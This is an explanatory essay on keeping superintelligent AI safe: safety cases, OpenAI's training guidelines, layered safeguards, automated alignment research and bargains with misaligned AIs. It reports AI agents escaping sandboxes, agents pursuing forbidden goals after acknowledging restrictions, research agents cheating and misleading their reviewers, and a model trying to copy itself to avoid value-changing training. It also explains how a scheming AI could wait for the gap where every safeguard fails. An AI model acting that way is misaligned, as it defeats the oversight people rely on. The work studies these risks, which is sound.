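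One reason to have so many layers is that some problems are rare. Suppose 10 sessions in a million involve scheming, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions. It will flag about 10 sessions with scheming and 1,000 without, so about 99% of its flags will be wrong. The classifier is still useful because it narrows a million sessions to about 1,000, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for concluding that the AI was scheming.

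A lack of flags is harder to interpret because the classifier may not cover the concept that matters, especially if the AI is a superintelligence with concepts that people lack. The model organisms may also differ from an AI whose misalignment arose by accident. Anthropic's simpler way of checking its features works only if the features keep their meaning through the later stages of training, which the sketch calls the optimistic scenario. Developers also have to keep the detectors out of training, or the model might learn to avoid setting them off.

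Inspection is therefore better at finding misalignment than at ruling it out. Anthropic didn't think any of its sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage. The sketch based on features also assumed favourable results from experiments that nobody had yet done.

### Safety cases

Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases into nuclear regulation in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and they later spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

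A safety case for the laboratory AI could rest on three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What greater capability does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't do the harm | Tests of dangerous abilities | Makes it less likely to be true |
| It would be stopped | Attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards | Makes it less likely to be true |
| It wouldn't try | Its behaviour, its training records and its internal activity | Makes it harder to check, but not necessarily less true |

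The simplest safety argument for earlier models was that they couldn't do the harm, but developers are becoming unable to make that argument in one area after another. Help Net Security reports that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. After that, the company could no longer base a safety case in that area on the model's inability. The argument can also be wrong without anyone noticing, because a model might hide an ability during tests.

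Anthropic wrote its sketches for a model at this stage, assuming that developers couldn't rule out the model's ability to cause a catastrophe or sabotage their work. Such a model might hide its abilities or motives until its release. It might also harm the company through many small acts, such as misleading summaries of experiments, or corrupt the safety checks it was asked to help with. Developers then need evidence that the model hasn't tampered with their evidence, which Anthropic calls a "recursive challenge".

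The claim that the AI would be stopped lasts longer, but it weakens as the capability gap widens between the AI and its supervisors. This leaves more and more of the argument to the claim that it wouldn't try. Suppose the company thinks about the risk of serious harm as

P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if able and tries).

With values of 5%, 10% and 10%, the risk is 0.05%. Suppose a later model is certainly able to do the harm and its supervisors would fail to stop it 80% of the time. To keep the risk at 0.05%, the chance that it tries must be no more than 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600. The earlier model could meet the same standard while being misaligned enough to try 1 time in 10.

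Several thousand tests can't establish a figure like 1 in 1,600, because an AI that has decided to behave well until it has a real chance to take over would pass every test for that same reason. The company needs evidence about what produces the good behaviour, and at present most of that comes from the AI's written reasoning, its internal activity and records of its training. Developers therefore know least about how to support the claim that matters most for a superintelligence.

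### OpenAI's proposal for training

Most safety cases concern the release of a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for making them earlier, before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Such runs can themselves be dangerous, as OpenAI had just learned from agents that got out of their sandboxes before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers haven't met before.

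Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, The Indian Express reports that developers should use both AI agents and people to check the training data, and should penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which work must stop. Evidence about containment includes repeated test attacks on the sandboxes and the systems around them, and records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. Monitoring should miss as little misconduct as possible, even if this means more false alarms.

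Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives more detail about who makes the decisions. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Discovering a new flaw that might undermine the case also triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

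These rules address several of the failures that led to the Hugging Face incident. The company let tests resume in July. Under these rules, it would first have to write down its reasons for thinking a run was safe, and someone would have the job of arguing against them. An unanswered alert would also stop the run without waiting for a person to understand the alert.

However, everyone with a veto works for the company. Bu reports that the guidelines partly compensate for this by making senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case and counting safety in their performance reviews. The guidelines also commit the company to giving auditors enough access to check the safety case and to publishing the findings after serious incidents. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put the industry far ahead of where it was at the time.

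Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that by November OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. The company had therefore built safety cases into its procedures, but a link to an approved safety case doesn't show how good its arguments are.

### When layers of protection add up

OpenAI says in its November account of its safeguards that it uses several layers to avoid depending on any one of them. The balance between these layers changes as a model moves from research to general use. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) adds details about the middle stage, when employees can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's code and internal messages.

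| Stage | What the model does | Safeguards that OpenAI leans on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and takes tests in sandboxes | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Does practical work for employees | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Works for customers and the public | Increasingly, alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI says that during research it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses in the isolation. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. As a model gains access, isolation provides less protection and the company relies more on the model's aims. Isolation is the safeguard the company understands best and alignment the one it understands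 least, so this shift is sensible only if testing has meanwhile produced good evidence about the model's aims.

Several safeguards can be much safer than one, but only if they rarely fail together. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three at once. That cause arises 5% of the time, so all three fail together at least 5% of the time. Independent failures in the other 95% of cases add only about 0.01 percentage points.

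| Share of each safeguard's failures due to the common cause | All three fail together | With a fourth similar safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even an unlikely common cause of failure can account for most of the risk that all the safeguards fail together. If it does, a fourth safeguard with the same weakness hardly reduces that risk, and the company would do better to look for the cause.

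One possible cause is using similar AI models in every layer. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and considers this crucial for its safeguards to keep pace with model capabilities. It may well be right, but if the model in training, its monitor and the agents that secure its sandbox were all developed from the same earlier model, they might share a flaw. Using models from different developers would help, though those models are also trained on much of the same text.

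People can also make layers fail together, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it relied on the sandbox and left its misalignment monitors off. Design can reduce such dependence. OpenAI's system for halting a model is part of the central service that generates output, so it doesn't rely on each research job's code. According to Raj, the central service also refuses all requests if the halting system fails.

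A capable opponent makes the problem worse, because it can choose when to act. If an AI might be in any of 1,000 situations, and each of the three safeguards fails independently in 100 of them, all three will fail together in about one. An accident is equally likely in any of the 1,000 situations, so it would get past all three safeguards about 0.1% of the time. An AI that could identify the situation where they all fail, and wait for it, would get through almost every time. Good test results against accidents, or against an AI that doesn't plan, therefore don't show how well the same safeguards would work against a scheming AI.

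Layered safeguards can still help against an AI that is trying to defeat them, because it may not know where the gap is and could expose itself by looking for it. In September, monitoring caught an escape that isolation had failed to prevent. But this protection depends on the AI not knowing its surroundings, which is hard to count on with a superintelligence.

### Stopping a system that means well

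Even if the case for an AI's safety depends mostly on the claim that it wouldn't try to do harm, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that a company with good evidence for this claim would still need the rest of the case. They consider alignment necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to treat controllability as a separate goal. A controllable system is one that people can reliably interrupt, overrule, redirect or restrict while it is running, and that otherwise works normally.

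Alignment training makes acceptable behaviour more likely overall, but a person who presses stop needs the system to stop on that occasion, even if it is halfway through a long task and has reasons to continue. This resembles corrigibility, which is a disposition of the AI, but Li and colleagues also want machinery outside the model to enforce the order. They ask for commands that outrank the task, remain in force over many steps and leave a record that people can inspect.

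In a test of AI agents on 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction or other safety condition, an agent built on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, continued with the forbidden course of action in 63% of cases. The rate was 58% with one kind of additional safeguard and 59% with another. The agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same result another way.

The tasks were deliberately hostile, so these rates don't show how often an agent would disobey in ordinary use. The results are more useful for deciding what kind of safeguard to build. Both additions worked partly through the agent's choices, whereas a system that cuts off a model's output doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Li and colleagues propose such a system, but they don't claim to have a complete technical solution.

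OpenAI has reached a similar view about much more capable systems. According to A News, Altman and Brockman warn that even an AI designed to act as people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Even if people could stop the system, they would have to notice in time that its plan was going wrong.

These arguments count against the view that alignment alone would be enough, but they give much less support to replacing it with controllability. If a superintelligence wanted to keep going, relying on an external stop would be another way of claiming that it would be stopped, with the same weakness. A stop is most dependable when the AI does not want to evade it, and it then protects people from mistakes and careless commands.

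### Objections to safety cases as developers write them

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests haven't found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and for which test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

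They also criticise cases that attach test results to a claim without explaining why the results support it. In the laboratory example, "the AI passed 500 tests" doesn't support "the AI won't sabotage research" unless someone argues that a saboteur would probably have failed. Test awareness weakens that argument, because a saboteur that knew it was being tested could behave well to pass. Without the argument, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that formally approves a decision already made.

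Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue that its system is safe may well look harder for reasons to believe it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies to the safety cases AI developers have been writing.

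OpenAI's guidelines meet some of these objections. They start the safety argument during training, and the dissenting report gives someone a reason to look for contrary evidence. But they cover only reinforcement learning and leave deployment to other procedures, while Feakins and colleagues want a single argument covering the system's whole life. The comparison with aircraft also has limits, because an engineer can explain why a turbine blade has its shape, whereas nobody chose the numbers inside a language model one by one. Careful training records would show what developers intended, but developers would still need to find out how the model had turned out.

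Evidence from outside the company could help with both bias and paper safety. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work inside the company as assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three questions concern whether a model would attempt subversion, and the fourth concerns whether it would be stopped.

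Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Critics still think the access is too narrow. Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

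Six people with good access could learn a lot about today's models in four months. If they were reviewing a superintelligence, they would face the same capability gap as the company's own reviewers, and would probably need help from AI systems already shown to be trustworthy.

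## Using weaker AI systems to solve alignment

Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence or how to supervise one reliably. Many researchers hope that weaker AI systems can help them solve both problems. Developers would supervise a system that is useful but can't yet take over, have it do alignment research, and use the results to build a more capable system that deserves more trust. Control would keep the early systems safe until alignment was good enough to rely on instead.

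The main argument for the plan is speed. If AI systems work on making AI more capable while people still do alignment research by hand, the alignment research will probably fall behind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith therefore wants developers to aim first for an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and might be much easier, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align this weaker AI. Once developers had such an AI, the rest of the work would go faster.

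### One cycle of the plan

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a repeating cycle in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. For example, a company that has Agent 1 and wants to build Agent 2 would use Agent 1 to help align Agent 2.

1. The company checks that Agent 1 isn't scheming, or supervises it closely enough to limit the harm if it is. If the company gets this wrong, Agent 1 could sabotage all the work that follows.
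2. Agent 1 and human researchers look for ways to align Agent 2. They may not find any, but the company would then know that it had failed and could stop.
3. The company trains Agent 2 with the new methods and tests it. The tests may measure something other than alignment.
4. The researchers combine their evidence into one estimate of the chance that Agent 2 is scheming. The estimate may be far too low even if every study behind it is sound.
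5. If the estimate is low enough, the company puts Agent 2 to work, partly on aligning Agent 3. Any mistake that nobody noticed carries over into the next cycle.

The early agents would mostly write code and run experiments, while people set the goals and judged the results. Later agents would choose research directions, invent new ways to measure alignment, and write the safety assessments themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at that stage to a funding body that reviews the work of its grant holders. The hope is that each agent only has to help align one slightly more capable than itself.

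### The sweet spot

The plan needs AI systems capable enough to help greatly with safety but too weak to take over, given the safeguards around them. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "sweet spot". Its upper limit depends partly on those safeguards, so better supervision and computer security would widen the range. AI systems could help improve both.

If developers can slow down for only a limited time, this range of AI capability is a good one to do it in, because earlier systems would be less capable helpers and later ones could take over.

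There may be no sweet spot in which AI systems are very useful for safety but can't yet take over, since they might become able to take over first. Even if there is one, developers might pass through it in a few months, or they might have enough time but fail to get good research out of their systems. Carlsmith also worries that AI could learn to speed up capabilities research well before it could speed up alignment research.

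He calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them to choose not to. AI can still help with safety there, but only if its aims are already good enough. The plan therefore postpones the need for alignment without removing it.

Some critics object that developers would need to solve alignment before they could safely use AI to solve it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, believed in early 2024 that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter humans. Carlsmith answers that an AI without a takeover option can do useful work before anyone has solved alignment. His argument is persuasive if an AI can be capable enough to do that work and still have no takeover option, but nobody will know whether that is possible until they are close to building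 such an AI.

### OpenAI's Superalignment project

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to carry out a version of this plan. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. The team wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to run many copies of it. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

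Its best-known research was about whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a weak model label examples, trained a stronger model on those labels, and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

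If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% with weak labels, and the strong model scores 80% with correct labels, then PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The researchers warned that their setting might be artificially easy, because the strong models had already learned from human text how people perform such tasks. A superintelligence would find no examples of superhuman performance in that text.

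Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, moved to Anthropic, which has since published some of the main experiments on automated alignment research.

### Sabotage or honest mistakes

Control protects the plan against an AI that deliberately spoils its research. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth argues that the plan is more likely to fail because the research is bad and nobody notices. This "slop", as he calls it, looks fine at first glance, and researchers can't test it properly without building a superintelligence. In the scenario he finds most likely, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence, believes a plausible but wrong answer, and goes ahead.

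He expects the obvious precautions to fail as well. Researchers could ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but finding arguments that convince a particular group of people is easier than solving the problem. An AI that flatters its users might find clever reasons why their favourite ideas will work. Even good evidence that the AI isn't scheming wouldn't show that its answer is right.

The value of control therefore depends on how likely each kind of failure is. Suppose that sabotage ruins the research with probability *s*, and that if it doesn't, an unnoticed mistake ruins it with probability *e*. The chance of failure is s + (1 − s)e. The table uses invented numbers.

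| | Sabotage 5%, mistakes 40% | Sabotage 40%, mistakes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 43% | 43% |
| Control prevents all sabotage | 40% | 5% |
| Better checking halves the mistakes | 24% | 42% |

Wentworth thinks the world is more like the left-hand column. Shlegeris still thinks sabotage by early systems is well worth preventing, and that sceptics should have to show that scheming isn't a problem. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control. Getting it out of an honest AI is, in his view, a separate problem that people should also study.

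The two broadly agree that control doesn't fix slop, but they still disagree about how serious a problem scheming will be in early systems. The Hugging Face incident slightly supports Wentworth's view, because the agents cheated without much effort to deceive people. But a successful schemer would leave little evidence, so the incident can't settle the question.

### Why mistakes could be hard to find

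Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and reach a conclusion close to Wentworth's. They accept that human research also contains mistakes, but think AI mistakes will be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might choose a file name for a scheming test that lets the model being tested work out exactly what the test is for. Agents can write far more than people have time to read, and their best arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

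The agents may also make similar mistakes, because they share training data and methods. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and its agents produce ten studies that find no scheming. Each study was certain to find none if the model was harmless, and had a 50% chance of finding none if it was scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them find no scheming in any model. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies with the same assumption would hardly lower it.

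In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. But researchers who are wrong about whether an AI would take over may not get a chance to correct themselves.

### Which questions have checkable answers

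Some alignment research is easier to check. Carlsmith distinguishes work that people can judge by a numerical score, work that resembles ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

| Question | How people can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Does this training make a model lie less often on a particular test? | Run the test |
| Does a reviewer catch mistakes that researchers planted? | Count how many it catches |
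| Why does the training change behaviour in new situations? | Use each explanation to predict new results, then run the experiments |
| Do low rates of lying on tests show that a model wouldn't take over? | Mostly by argument, because the decisive test is too dangerous |
| How much should many related studies reassure us? | Partly by statistics and partly by judging what they have in common |

Leike's *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* mentions the simple precaution of using an untrusted model only for work that people can reliably evaluate. This would allow the first two kinds of question in the table and perhaps the third, but the company has to answer the last two before it can trust the next model.

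Carlsmith hopes that AI can help indirectly with the harder alignment work. Once AI systems can do good experimental research, they could run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge that work. They could compare ways of splitting a difficult question into easier ones, study how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and improve the tools for looking inside models. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a safe AI researcher of top human ability without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, though he thinks a safety case will always need some judgement.

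He also points out that companies have commercial reasons to solve much of this problem. An AI that reports false progress is no more useful for designing drugs or better AI than for alignment research. However, companies might solve the problem only after AI had become dangerously capable, and a failed drug is easier to recover from than a misaligned superintelligence.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about splitting up questions, because some of the smaller questions would still need expert judgement and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that might all be wrong for the same reason. Carlsmith's approach could still produce better judges than people have now, but people would need a way to tell when those judges were good enough.

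### Experiments with a clear score

The strongest results so far come from problems with a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Two human researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 in seven days. The AI researchers reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

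Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well on coding, with 0.47. Another method helped with mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this isn't strong evidence against the approach. But it shows that a method's nearly perfect score on small models may not predict how well it works on a large one.

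*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment. The researchers gave each of ten known failures, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, to a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results. They couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the trained model's general abilities.

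For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

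Their final experiment is the closest so far to one cycle of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

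This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on that same audit, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had received some alignment training. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive training on other tasks. More importantly, people had already identified the failures and built ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or too rare to measure.

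The agents in both Anthropic studies sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating affected the main results. However, the true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, and it may have missed the same things in each role.

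### Experiments without one

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

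They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the best ones too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

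The other agent tried several ways to build a detector, failed, and concluded that no detector of that kind could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". This illustrates Wentworth's fear, since an alignment researcher who believed such a conclusion might abandon a method that could have worked. Here the authors saw the mistake, and AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms during the work. But the authors had spent months on the question, and nobody has comparable experience of aligning a superintelligence.

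Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same problems. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also says that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design. The team found no significant cheating, and the agents reported negative results rather than inventing more exciting ones.

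AI companies describe faster progress. In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI was starting to improve itself, citing Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Both claims could be true without contradicting the case studies, because an agent can save weeks of engineering and still be bad at deciding what to investigate.

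Together, these results fit Carlsmith's worry that AI will speed up capabilities research first. Developers can measure most capabilities directly, but they have no reliable way to score progress on many of the important questions about alignment. The agents may improve at open-ended research, but so far they have mainly helped with alignment work that people already knew how to check.

### Whether control encourages developers to go on

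Control might also increase the overall danger by making scheming AI systems useful. If early systems schemed too much to do reliable work, companies would have less reason to build stronger ones. Carlsmith lists related worries that using AI for safety could give developers an excuse to press ahead, make them complacent, and distract them from restraint. Wentworth considers false confidence a central route to disaster, because a company may build a stronger AI after an early one convinces the company that it can manage the risks.

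OpenAI's recent decisions show how this could happen. After the September escape, the company resumed training once it had strengthened its safeguards. Better supervision might also have made releasing GPT-6.1 Astra seem acceptable.

Shlegeris had pointed out that most plans share this drawback, but still thinks that making AI safer for a given amount of usefulness is a good bet. Another participant argued that preventing sabotage speeds up superintelligence research only to the extent that scheming systems would have sabotaged it. Those systems might find alignment research easier to sabotage than capabilities research, because its results are harder to measure. In that case, preventing sabotage would help alignment more.

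Control could make a catastrophe more likely if it lets developers continue when they would otherwise stop. But if they would continue anyway, removing control would only make their systems more dangerous. Because of competition, most companies seem more likely to continue than to stop, but a company can also use supervised AI to look for reasons to stop. Carlsmith suggests that automated research could produce evidence that alignment is too hard to solve in time, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

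## Bargains with AI systems and balances between them

If nobody can give a superintelligence the right aims in time, people might still be able to live with a misaligned one. They could offer it a deal it prefers to rebellion, or build several AIs and rely on each to keep the others in check. Both strategies try to make cooperation the better choice even for a misaligned AI.

### What a deal has to beat

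In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. A bargain is meant to make the cooperative option more attractive.

Suppose the laboratory AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and the company offers it a deal worth 20. If the AI's chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100p, so it prefers the deal only while *p* is below 20%. The deal works if supervision holds the chance of success to 10%, but not if the chance rises to 30%. More generally, if success is worth S, failure F and the deal D, the AI prefers the deal when

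p < (D − F) / (S − F).

The AI also has to trust the offer. If it thinks the company is only 50% likely to pay, the deal is worth 10 to it, and the threshold falls to 10%.

Under the formula, the company could also make the deal more attractive by making failure worse for the AI. If a failed takeover were worth −50 to the AI, it would prefer the deal up to a 47% chance of a successful takeover. Carlsmith advises against such threats, partly because the AIs may matter morally. He also thinks that powerful agents threatening one another could lead to some of the worst possible futures, since each would commit to harm that served no other purpose. He is more open to withholding a reward, just as you can stop paying a plumber who tried to rob you without setting out to hurt him.

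### When an AI would accept

One of the five conditions Carlsmith discusses for a successful bargain is that the AI isn't already dominant. Offering someone money for their help makes little difference if they can easily steal it and don't mind stealing. Similarly, a superintelligence with many easy routes to power could take whatever people offered, along with everything else.

The reward must also be something the AI wants, which is hard to arrange if the AI hides its aims. The company could offer something useful for many goals, such as computing power, or save a copy of the AI and promise to reward it once researchers understand its aims. The company might also learn from the AI's response. If an AI that claims only to want to help users accepts computers of its own and does something bizarre with them, the company has learned that the claim was false. But computing power is also useful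 to a rogue AI, so giving it as a reward can weaken the company's other safeguards.

For a bargain to work, the reward has to be worth more to the AI if it cooperates than if it goes rogue. A company can't reward an AI for having no secret plans if it can't tell whether the AI has any. It can reward things that it can check, such as an admission that the AI deliberately did badly on a test, which the AI can prove by doing the task properly. Some benefits don't need conditions. For example, legal protection for all AIs would be worth more to those that cooperated, because a successful takeover would probably destroy the legal system.

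A bargain also depends on whether the AI believes the developer's promises. A company can usually keep a short-term promise about how it will treat an AI in its own laboratory, but a promise about the distant future depends on people it doesn't control. Even a sincere offer may not convince an AI whose developers often deceive it in tests. As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic once offered a test model a reward for revealing its goal, which included spending at least three-fifths of its time coding, and then didn't provide the reward. He suggests that developers reserve one channel for statements that are always true. Control research often relies on staged opportunities to misbehave, so developers who want to use both control and bargaining need such a channel or something like it.

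The last condition is that people can afford the price.

### Goals that are never satisfied

How much an AI would demand depends on how far a given amount of resources goes toward satisfying its goal. Suppose one AI wants to run as many experiments as possible, so twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. Another mainly wants to finish one research programme, and a ten-thousandth of the world's resources would give it half of everything it could want. The table shows the share of the world's resources each would have to be offered before it preferred a deal to attempting a takeover.

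| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Share for the AI that is never satisfied | Share for the easily satisfied AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.0025% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

The last column uses the formula 100*x*/(*x* + 0.0001) for the value of a share *x*. The numbers are invented, but they show why the kind of goal can matter more than the AI's strength. If even a very powerful AI had a goal that was easy to satisfy, people could get it to leave them alone by giving it a small share of the world. The AIs most likely to want the whole world would demand most of it in return.

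Carlsmith points out that how much people would lose in a bargain with an AI also depends on their own goals. People who would be content with a small part of a vastly richer world might not miss the rest. But people might have to offer the AI more if other AIs offered it a share in a takeover of their own.

An AI also needs a better offer as it becomes more capable. If its chance of success rises from 10% to 30% in a year, a deal worth 20 stops being good enough. An AI that expected this could accept the deal now and break it later. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies an argument from research on war that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the resulting security dilemma,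 in which people fear that an AI will soon be too strong to stop, and the AI expects them to try to shut it down before then.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about bargains with AIs that are not yet superintelligent, and about rewards that satisfy short-term or modest goals. Such a bargain could prevent an escape. Even an AI with no hope of escaping might hold back its best work, and a reward could persuade it to help properly with alignment research or to report what other AIs were planning.

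### Replacing coercion with a social contract

Some writers want AIs to have a recognised place in society instead of private deals with their developers. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current alignment methods amount to telling an AI to accept its designers' values or be destroyed. She thinks such a threat works only if the AI wants to survive and its designers can stay ahead of it permanently.

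She believes that current models already meet the first condition in a functional sense, in that they act to preserve themselves, whether or not they feel anything. Her evidence includes a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy itself elsewhere at 35–80% of opportunities after learning that training would change its values, compared with 0.5% without that information. She expects the second condition to fail once an AI thinks faster and better than its designers, and she argues that until then threats teach it to pretend.

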